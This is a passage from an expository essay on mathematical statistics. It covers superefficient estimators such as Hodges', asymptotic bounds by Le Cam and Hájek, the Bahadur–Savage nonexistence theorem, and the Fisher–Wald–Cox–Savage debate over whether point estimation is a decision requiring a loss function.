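| 10,000 | 0.00 | 10.0 | 50.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 500.5 | 1.00 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each column eventually settles at 0 or 1. But at every sample size some values of θ have a high scaled risk, and as n grows these values move towards zero and the risk at them increases. This does not show up when θ is held fixed while n grows.

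The estimator ignores the data and returns 0 whenever they are compatible with a value near 0, and the extra error this causes disappears in the limit at every fixed θ. Any other number would work in place of 0. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) generalises the construction by starting from any estimator with a limiting distribution and building another whose limiting variance is never larger and is smaller at some values. Like risk, limiting variance therefore cannot single out a best estimator.

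### The price of a gain at one value

An estimator that does much better than X̄ at one value must do worse at others nearby. Duchi and Ruan (2020), in *A constrained risk inequality for general losses*, calculate a minimum price for a given sample size. For squared error their argument is short. Suppose T has risk r when θ = 0, and let p₀ and p₁ be the densities of the data at 0 and at some other value θ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

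E_θ|T| = E₀[|T| p₁/p₀] ≤ √(r E₀[(p₁/p₀)²]) = √(r e^(nθ²)),

where the last step uses the normal density. If r is tiny, T must therefore be close to zero on average even when the true value is θ. Its average error is then at least |θ| − √(r e^(nθ²)), and its risk is at least the square of this number if the number is positive.

If an estimator has only 1% of the risk of X̄ at θ = 0, its risk at θ = 1.85/√n is at least 1.68 times that of X̄. With 10,000 readings, any estimator that matches the risk of Hodges's estimator at θ = 0 has a scaled risk of at least 42 at θ = 0.066. Hodges's estimator itself reaches a scaled risk of about 69, near θ = 0.088.

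Vos calculated the risk of a milder version, which halves X̄ inside the threshold instead of replacing it with zero. Its scaled risk peaks at 2.5 for 100 readings and 6.0 for 1,000. Near θ = 0 the halved average varies half as much as X̄, but its expected value also moves only half as far when θ changes, so it is no better than X̄ at showing whether θ has moved. Vos concludes that no estimator can exceed the Fisher information when we judge estimators by the information they carry. Expected loss is a different criterion, and an estimator can still have a smaller expected loss than X̄ at θ = 0.

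### Exceptions of measure zero

Lucien Le Cam announced in 1952 that an estimator can beat the bound only on a set of measure zero, meaning one that intervals of arbitrarily small total length can cover, such as any finite set of points. Vovk recounts that Le Cam's published proof was wrong, and that Le Cam and R. R. Bahadur later gave correct ones. Their theorem assumes a smooth model and an estimator whose scaled error has a normal limit at every θ.

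For a normal mean, averaging over a prior shows why the theorem is plausible. Suppose that an estimator had a limiting scaled risk of at most 1 everywhere and less than 1 throughout some interval. Averaged over a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the limit would be below 1. But the lowest possible average under this prior, that of the Bayes estimator, is n/(n + 1), which tends to 1. (To make the limit of the averages equal the average of the limits, one has to cap the loss.)

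Without the cap, the high risks near zero count in full. With 10,000 readings, Hodges's estimator has an average scaled risk of about 3.65 under this prior. The average grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/4), even though the limit of the scaled risk at each θ is 1 or less.

A set of measure zero can still contain the value that matters most. Vovk gives the example of θ = 0 meaning that two treatments do not differ. If a statistician gives that single value a positive probability, the argument from a smooth prior fails. In the example with 10,000 readings, suppose the prior gives θ = 0 probability q and otherwise follows the normal prior. Hodges's estimator then has the lower average risk if q is above about 73%.

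Vovk also narrows the set of possible exceptions. If a computer program can calculate an estimator, under weak conditions the estimator can beat the bound only at parameter values that a program can calculate to any accuracy. There are only countably many such values.

*The Role of Hajek's Convolution Theorem in Statistical Theory* (Beran, 1995) warns against treating the exceptions as unimportant. The James–Stein estimator improves on the sample averages at every finite sample size, but its advantage vanishes as n grows if the means are fixed at any values other than all zero, so it beats the bound only when all the means are zero. Beran calls the gain that remains at zero in the limit a "ghost" of the real improvement.

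### Regular estimators

Jaroslav Hájek proved a version of the bound in 1970 that has no exceptional values but covers fewer estimators. An estimator is regular at θ if √n times its error has the same limiting distribution when the true value is θ + h/√n, for every fixed h. This means that a shift of a few standard errors in the true value does not change the limiting distribution. Hodges's estimator is not regular at zero, because when the true value is h/√n and n is large, the estimate is almost always 0 and the scaled error is −h, which depends on h.

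Hájek's convolution theorem shows that the scaled error of a regular estimator has the same limiting distribution as Z + W, where Z is normal with variance 1/I(θ) and W is independent noise, so the limiting variance is at least 1/I(θ). The theorem assumes that the model is locally asymptotically normal, meaning roughly that the likelihood near θ behaves like that of a single normal observation with variance 1/(nI(θ)).

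For a normal mean, the same structure holds without taking a limit. If an estimator T is translation equivariant, T − X̄ does not change when all the readings shift by the same amount, so it depends only on the differences between them, which are independent of X̄. T is therefore X̄ plus independent noise. For the sample median in large samples, the noise has a variance of about 0.57/n, which raises the total variance from 1/n to about 1.57/n. Regularity is a weaker form of translation equivariance that applies only in the limit and only to small shifts.

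Pfanzagl (2003), in *Asymptotic Bounds for Estimators Without Limit Distribution*, objects that the assumption enters "like a 'deus ex machina'" if we read the theorem as approximately true of large samples. Every actual sample is finite, so nobody has a reason to want a limiting distribution for its own sake. Pfanzagl therefore regards the approach as a technical device for finding the bound. Vovk quotes a related complaint from the statistician Jacob Wolfowitz, that anyone can become the chess champion of a town if its better players are ineligible. The complaint applies here because requiring regularity excludes the James–Stein estimator, which is not regular when all the means are zero.

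### The worst case near each value

Hájek's local asymptotic minimax theorem (1972) covers every estimator, but it bounds the greatest risk near θ instead of the risk at θ. For squared error, the greatest scaled risk among values within c/√n of θ has a limit of at least 1/I(θ) as n and then c go to infinity. The theorem again assumes a smooth model, and it gives similar bounds for many other symmetric losses.

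No estimator can have a scaled risk much below 1 throughout the neighbourhood of θ, for the same reason that X̄ is minimax. For a normal mean, a prior centred on θ with a standard deviation of 10/√n gives the Bayes estimator an average scaled risk of 100/101, or 0.99, and no estimator has a lower average under that prior. With 10,000 readings, Hodges's estimator has a scaled risk of 25 when the true mean is 0.05, five standard errors from zero.

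Vovk thought this was perhaps the dominant approach by 2008. Pfanzagl calls the theorem "not very informative". It does not rule out an estimator that beats the bound at every θ, or show that an estimator that beats the bound at one θ must be strictly worse than the bound nearby. Pfanzagl's alternative extends Le Cam's result to estimators without a limiting distribution. For any sequence of growing sample sizes, the probability that the estimate is within a fixed number of standard errors of θ can stay above its value under the optimal normal distribution only for a set of θ values of measure zero.

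The results support different claims about the variance 1/(nI(θ)):

| Result | Estimators it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Le Cam | Those with a normal limit at every θ | Gains on a set of measure zero |
| Hájek's convolution theorem | Regular estimators | Gains by estimators that are not regular |
| Local asymptotic minimax theorem | All | Gains at θ itself, if the risk nearby is high |

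In Example A, X̄ attains the bound in every row. With three or more means, the James–Stein estimator also attains the worst-case bound, so that bound is no reason to prefer either estimator.

### Convergence at each distribution and at all of them

The trouble with Hodges's estimator is that its scaled risk converges pointwise but not uniformly. Pointwise convergence means that for every θ there is a sample size beyond which the scaled risk stays close to its limit. For nonzero θ, that sample size has to be much larger than 1/θ⁴, which is 10,000 for θ = 0.1 and 100 million for θ = 0.01. Convergence is uniform if one sample size is large enough for every θ. The scaled risk of X̄ converges uniformly, because √n times the error has the same normal distribution at every θ and every n.

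X̄ loses this property if we drop the assumption that the readings are normal. Suppose a quantity equals 10,000 with probability 0.0001 and 0 otherwise, so that its mean is 1. A sample of 100 observations is all zeros with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The sample average is then 0, just as it would be if the quantity were always 0.

The average is still consistent, because the variance is finite. With 100 million observations its standard error is 0.01. But a distribution that takes the value 10¹⁰ with probability 10⁻¹⁰, and 0 otherwise, also has mean 1, and 100 million observations from it are all zero 99% of the time. No sample size is large enough to make the average reliable for every distribution with finite variance.

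No other estimator solves the problem. If we multiply the value 10,000 by m, the mean becomes m, but a sample of 100 is still all zeros 99% of the time. By the two-point bound, the risks at this distribution and at the one that is always 0 add up to at least 0.495m². Since m can be as large as we like, every estimator of the mean has unbounded risk over such distributions.

### The theorem of Bahadur and Savage

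Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved a general result of this kind about tests and confidence intervals in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Chen (2023) lists the conditions on the family of distributions in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. Every member must have a finite mean, every real number must be the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members must also be a member. The family of distributions with finite variance satisfies these conditions.

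Suppose that a test of whether the mean is zero is wrong at most 5% of the time when the mean really is zero, whichever member produced the data. Then the test detects a nonzero mean at most 5% of the time too:

1. Let P be a member with a mean m other than zero. Draw from P with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from a member with mean −(1 − ε)m/ε. This mixture has mean zero.
2. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, all n observations from the mixture come from P.
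3. If the test rejects a zero mean with probability β under P, it does so with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿβ under the mixture. Since the mixture has mean zero, this is at most 0.05.
4. As ε can be as small as we like, β is at most 0.05.

Someone who ignored the data and rejected at random 5% of the time would do just as well.

The mixing argument also applies to a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated from the data that must contain the mean in at least 95% of samples. If the data come from a distribution with mean zero, a nearly identical mixture has a mean of one million. The interval must therefore contain one million, or any other number, about 95% of the time. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) concludes, no interval of finite length can meet this requirement for all distributions on the real line. The usual interval based on the normal approximation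 is still accurate for any one distribution with finite variance once the sample is large enough, but the sample size needed depends on the unknown distribution.

### What has to be assumed about the data

Inference about a mean becomes possible again if we rule out some distributions. For data between 0 and 1, *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) studies an interval that is valid at every sample size and, in large samples, as narrow as a valid interval can be. *Can we have it all* (2025) instead restricts the moments of the distribution, and modifies the usual interval so that it is valid in finite samples and its coverage approaches the intended level as the sample grows.

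If we know only that the data cannot be negative, we can get a lower bound on the mean but no useful upper one, because rare, enormous values can raise the mean but not lower it. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, develop tests for this case, which a company could use to check whether its average revenue per customer exceeds a target. But the hundred zeros in the example above cannot rule out a mean of 1 or one million.

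Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, measure how much rare values matter with a number α between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of the variance that comes from values common enough to show up in the sample. The width of the best possible interval is proportional to 1/√(nα), so nα acts as an effective sample size. For the quantity that is usually 0 and occasionally 10,000, α is about 0.0001 when n is 100, so the effective sample size is about 0.01.

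One cannot reliably estimate α from the data. Hammouda and colleagues prove that an interval valid for every distribution with α above some level must be wide enough for the hardest of them, even if the data come from an easy one. They give insurance claims and financial returns as examples where a few extreme values belong to the population, so discarding them would change the mean being estimated. Anyone who wants a narrower interval has to assume, before seeing the data, that rare values contribute less to the variance.

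## Whether estimating a quantity is a decision

Comparing estimators by their risk assumes that estimating a quantity involves a loss. Fisher and several later statisticians denied that it does in scientific research. If they were right, the proof that no estimator has the least risk for every value of the parameter is not relevant to scientific research.

### Wald's case

Wald said that a decision problem arises when someone must choose among alternatives and the best choice depends on an unknown distribution. His first example was whether to accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after inspecting only some of them. Estimation has the same structure, with the possible values of the parameter as the alternatives.

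He fitted several established methods into this scheme by giving each a loss:

| Method | Loss | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimator with the least variance | Squared error | Its variance |
| Pitman's estimator, with the best chance of being within c of θ | 0 if the error is at most c, otherwise 1 | Probability of a larger error |
| 95% confidence interval | 0 if it contains θ, otherwise 1 | 0.05 |
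| Test of a hypothesis | 0 for a correct verdict, 1 for a wrong one | Probability of a wrong verdict |

The interval needs a further condition, because the whole real line always contains θ. Wald allowed the statistician to limit the choice, for example to intervals of a given length.

A loss of 0 or 1 was also his answer to the difficulty of measuring how serious a scientific mistake is, since it only requires sorting decisions into right and wrong. But for an estimate, someone has to choose c. In Example A, X̄ is within 0.1 of θ only 25% of the time, but within 0.5 89% of the time.

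### Fisher, Tukey and Cox on scientific research

Fisher (1955), in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, mainly attacked Wald's account of significance tests. He attributed the attempt to treat these tests as an "acceptance procedure", like the inspection of a batch, to several misapprehensions. He thought phrases such as "errors of the second kind" had misled mathematicians who had no personal contact with the natural sciences.

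A buyer knows roughly what a bad batch costs, but Fisher argued in 1935 that nobody can know the loss from a wrong conclusion in pure research. He added that such a loss would in any case be "inadmissible and irrelevant in judging the state of the scientific evidence". Spanos (2012), in *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*, quotes this passage and gives the example of a new drug study. The researcher, the drug company and the government would each lose something different if the result were wrong, but the evidence is the same for all three.

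John Tukey distinguished decisions from conclusions in a 1955 talk, published in 1960, which Lakens (2022) summarises in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*. Deciding means acting for the present as if something were true, which people can do with very little evidence. They can even act on incompatible assumptions, for example by buying both a train ticket for a holiday in three months and life insurance in case they die tomorrow. A conclusion is a statement that scientists accept "unless and until unusually strong evidence to the contrary arises", and they reach it without considering the consequences of particular actions.

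Tukey thought that someone has to choose the procedure for drawing conclusions, and asked whether that choice is itself a decision or a conclusion. Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, calls it a decision, but uses another of Tukey's remarks to argue that scientists still need conclusions to communicate. A scientist gains little from knowing that a colleague with different evidence, in a different situation, decided to act as if something were true.

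This explains why conclusions are useful, but drawing them still involves judging how bad different errors are. Tukey wanted conclusions to have low error rates. With the same data, a lower rate of false discoveries means more missed ones, so anyone who prefers a 1% rate to a 5% rate is weighing one kind of mistake against the other. But a whole field can make that choice once instead of for every result.

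Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, defined a statistical inference as a statement about a population, given with a measure of the statement's uncertainty. Losses usually play no direct part in an inference. A decision also takes account of losses and prior information, and the decision theories of the time did not directly measure uncertainty.

By this definition, Cox wrote, "strict point estimation represents a decision". Someone in Example A who reports only the number 3.2 is making a decision, but adding the standard error of 0.32 makes it an inference. Cox also counted confidence intervals as inferences, but a test with a fixed rule for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis as a decision. He therefore agreed with Wald that a single-number estimate is a decision, but disagreed with the idea that all of statistics consists of decisions.

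Cox accepted that acting without considering the consequences is irrational. But people disagree about losses and prior information, so he thought it helpful to establish first what the data show. Sometimes the data are so clear that only people with extreme opinions remain in doubt. He also anticipated the reply that making an inference means deciding to make a statement. He answered that decision theory starts with a list of possible decisions, whereas a main problem of inference is to work out which statements are useful and what they mean.

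Another of his examples shows that good average performance can conflict with a sensible reading of the data. A fair coin determines which of two instruments will measure θ, and the experimenter knows which one was used. Suppose the instruments have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and the experimenter wants to test whether θ is 0 or 1 with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting 0. One could apply the 5% limit to each instrument separately, but the test detects θ = 1 more often overall if it allows a 10% error rate for the imprecise instrument and almost none for the precise one. The chance of detection with the imprecise instrument then rises from 26% to 39%. However, someone who used that instrument would report an error rate of 5% when the relevant rate is 10%.

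Risk has the same defect. The reading, as an estimator of θ, has a risk of 0.505, the average of 1 and 0.01, which is wrong for both instruments. The defect comes from averaging over data sets that did not occur, not from using a loss, since posterior expected loss avoids it.

### Spanos's argument about the true value

Spanos extended Fisher's objection to cover estimation. He argues that frequentist inference, in which probabilities describe only how data vary, aims to learn the true value, θ*, so an estimator's quality depends on its behaviour at or around θ*. Decision theory instead considers the risk at every θ and uses a loss that does not come from the data.

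His main example compares X̄ with a "crystal ball" estimator that always reports 7,405,926. Both are admissible, so he concludes that admissibility is useless as a minimum requirement and proposes consistency instead.

He is right that admissibility does not exclude the constant estimator, but judging estimators only at θ* does not exclude it either. If θ* is 7,405,926, no estimator has a smaller error there. The constant looks bad only when we consider how it would perform at other values of θ, which is what the risk function describes. Consistency excludes the constant only because consistency, too, must hold for every θ.

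Spanos himself describes a 95% confidence interval as covering the true mean, "whatever that happens to be", with probability 95%. Since nobody knows θ*, such a guarantee has to hold for every possible θ. Anything that holds for all θ also holds for the true one, though he treats "for all θ" and "at the true θ" as opposites.

He also argues that expected losses are not legitimate errors because they belong to values of θ rather than to procedures, as error probabilities do. But a risk function describes a procedure too, and the error rates of tests and intervals, which he accepts, are risks with a loss of 0 or 1.

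His second premise, about the source of the loss, is more convincing. A factory may be able to calculate what a mistake costs, but elsewhere the statistician usually picks a loss, and that choice can change which estimator is best. Spanos quotes Erich Lehmann, a supporter of decision theory, who warned that an arbitrary choice such as squared error can give a misleading ranking.

One of the illustrations does not work, though, because its loss does not depend on the estimate a, as a loss in Wald's sense does. In it, a manufacturer of bolts knows that the buyer will check only the first and last boxes. Spanos takes ((X₁ + Xₙ)/2 − θ)² as the loss and finds that the best estimator is the average of the first and last readings, which is inconsistent. But this formula is just the squared error of that estimator, which in Example A has a risk of 0.5, five times that of X̄.

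Spanos prefers to take the measure of distance from the model itself, such as squared distance for normal data and absolute distance for data with a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|x − θ|). These distances appear in the likelihood, where they measure how far the observations are from a candidate value, whereas a loss measures how far an estimate is from the true value.

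The Kullback–Leibler divergence answers that question using only the model. For two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by d, it is d²/2. For two Laplace distributions with scale 1, it is |d| + e^(−|d|) − 1, which is close to d²/2 when d is small and close to |d| − 1 when |d| is large. So a loss can come from the model alone, but it need not be the distance Spanos names, and using it is still a choice.

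### Comparing estimators without choosing a loss

We can sometimes say that one estimator is more accurate than another without choosing a loss. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) lists a criterion that uses only probabilities. One estimator is better than another if, for every θ, it is at least as likely to fall within any given margins around θ, and more likely for some margins and some θ. In Example A, X̄ is better in this sense than any other weighted average of the readings. It therefore has a lower expected loss for any loss that increases with the error on each side.

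In much of his work on large samples, Fisher could compare estimators by their probable errors without stating a loss. If two estimators have normal distributions centred on θ, the one with the smaller variance is more likely to be within any given distance of θ.

The criterion does not rank other pairs, such as Hoff's two gambles. The first, with errors of 0.1 or 0.6, is more likely to be within 0.15 of θ, but the second, with errors of 0.2 or 0.3, is more likely to be within 0.5.

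A different criterion asks which of two estimators is closer to θ more often. Savage gives an example, with errors of 0, 1 or 2, in which the two criteria disagree:

| Probability | Error of the first estimator | Error of the second estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 2/11 | 0 | 1 |
| 2/11 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/11 | 1 | 2 |
| 5/11 | 2 | 0 |

The first estimator is closer with probability 6/11, but the second is more likely to be exactly right (5/11 against 4/11) and to be off by at most 1 (7/11 against 6/11).

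Vos (2026) judges estimators by the information they carry about θ, which requires no loss function. But X̄ + 5 carries the same information as X̄, because it varies exactly as X̄ does and its expected value moves just as far when θ changes, yet it is too high by 5 on average. Preferring X̄ requires caring about the distance between the estimate and θ.

### Replies from Neyman and Savage

Fisher had linked the idea of a loss from faulty judgements to Russian and American ways of thinking. In his 1956 reply to Fisher's article, Neyman traced the idea to Laplace and Gauss. This shows that the idea is older than industrial inspection, but not that science needs it.

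Neyman's criticism of Fisher's practice was more effective. Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates had recommended field experiments that tested several treatments together, such as nitrogen and phosphate, with three repetitions or fewer. If a test found no significant interaction between two treatments, researchers were to judge each by its average effect. Yet Yates wrote that interactions are rarely certain to be negligible. Neyman had shown in 1935 that, with only three repetitions, such experiments could give completely misleading results far more often than the significance level suggested. He was pleased that Fisher's later book considered six repetitions.

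Choosing between three and six repetitions means weighing the cost of extra plots against the harm from larger errors, so both matter when planning an experiment, even if they play no part in reporting it.

Savage argued that an assertion is an act, so a theory of choosing acts also covers choosing what to assert. He rejected the advice to act as though one's best estimate were true. If people followed it, few would buy life insurance for next year, because few estimate that they will die so soon. Tukey used life insurance to separate decisions from conclusions, but Savage used it to show that a best estimate is a poor guide to action unless one also considers the consequences of being wrong.

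One objection to Savage's view was that the consequences of a scientific assertion are too subtle to assess. It is hard to say, for example, what would follow from asserting that the speed of light is between 2.99 × 10¹⁰ and 3.01 × 10¹⁰ centimetres per second. Savage replied that no journal would publish this assertion alone as research. He said a physicist would instead report the observations in condensed form, so that readers could act as though they had made the observations themselves. This reply brings him closer to Cox's position, because such a report does not require choosing a loss function.

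Savage (1958), in *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics*, wrote that science has goals and that mistakes in pursuing them cause losses, however abstract. He added that if any important problem of inference could not be discussed in economic terms, nobody seemed able to state it precisely enough to solve it. Kiefer (1977), in *The Foundations of Statistics – Are There Any?*, similarly thought the usual distinctions between decision and inference were either illusory or due to the difficulty of defining the setting precisely.

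Savage also defended squared error for cases where the actual loss is unknown. He said that the penalty for an error is often nearly proportional to its square for systematic reasons, and that these reasons are at least suggestive for pure science. One reason is that if a smooth loss is zero at θ and positive on both sides, its slope at θ is zero, so for small errors it is usually close to a multiple of the squared error. The approximation can be poor for large errors, and it does not apply to a loss with a kink at θ, such as absolute error.

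### How the loss changes the estimate

Suppose that 25 patients take a new drug and none of them has a certain side effect. Let p be the probability of the side effect, with a flat prior. The posterior density is 26(1 − p)²⁵, which is highest at 0 and has a long tail to the right. The best estimate depends on the loss:

| Loss | Best estimate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any error above a tiny tolerance, otherwise 0 | Posterior mode | 0 |
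| Absolute error | Posterior median | 0.026 |
| Squared error | Posterior mean | 0.037 |
| Absolute error, with underestimates nine times as costly | 90th percentile of the posterior | 0.085 |

The choice between absolute and squared error matters little here. Using the mean when the loss is absolute error raises the expected loss by about 6%, and using the median when the loss is squared error raises it by about 9%. Penalising underestimates more heavily matters much more, since it more than doubles the estimate. A regulator worried about missing a dangerous side effect might reasonably use 0.085.

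(The posterior median should not be confused with the sample median. Spanos writes that the sample median would be the best estimator of a normal mean under absolute error. But in Example A the average absolute error is about 0.25 for X̄ and 0.30 for the sample median.)

Reporting an interval avoids choosing one of these four numbers, but there is more than one 95% interval. The shortest runs from 0 to 0.109. The interval that leaves out 2.5% at each end runs from 0.001 to 0.132, so it excludes 0, the value with the highest posterior density. Cox discussed the same question for confidence intervals and called equal tails "a useful convention, and no more". He thought of the whole set of intervals, at all confidence levels, as the basic result, which makes the choice of interval much less important.

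The likelihood function does not depend on a prior or a loss. It gives the probability of the observed data for each value of p, here (1 − p)²⁵. If p were 0.01, a group of 25 patients would have no side effects 78% of the time. This probability is 28% for p = 0.05, 7% for p = 0.1 and 0.4% for p = 0.2. Readers can combine the function with their own priors and losses.

Savage considered the likelihood function a valid and important universal summary, though he did not think this depended on any distinction between science and business. Cox saw disadvantages in it, because it was not clear how to deal with additional unknown parameters or whether the same likelihood ratio means the same thing in different problems. A likelihood function also does not help a doctor who has to give a patient a single number.

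### What each side must concede

Supporters of decision theory must concede that the loss function is often chosen by convention, and that "the best estimator" means the best one for that loss. They must also concede that a scientist can report evidence without choosing a loss, as Savage's physicist does.

Critics must concede, as Cox did, that a single number is not a report of this kind. They must also accept that calling one estimator more accurate than another requires a measure of accuracy, and that nobody can apply that measure only at the true value without knowing that value.

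Giving up the loss would not produce a best estimator either. Suppose we instead compare estimators by their probabilities of being within given margins of θ. When θ = θ₁, the constant estimator θ₁ is within every margin with probability 1. An estimator at least as good as every constant would therefore have to equal θ with probability 1 whatever θ is, which is the same impossible requirement as before.

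Whether an assertion counts as an act is partly a question of words, and no result could settle it. Researchers could check how much the choice of loss matters in practice by recalculating published estimates under several plausible losses. If the estimates rarely moved by more than their standard errors, Spanos's complaint about arbitrary losses would have little practical importance.

Savage's challenge to state a precise problem of inference without economic terms can be at least partly met. One such problem is to summarise the data so that every reader, whatever their prior and loss, can do as well with the summary as with the full data. If the model is correct, the likelihood function solves this problem. The solution does not require choosing a particular loss, but the problem is still about readers who have decisions to make.
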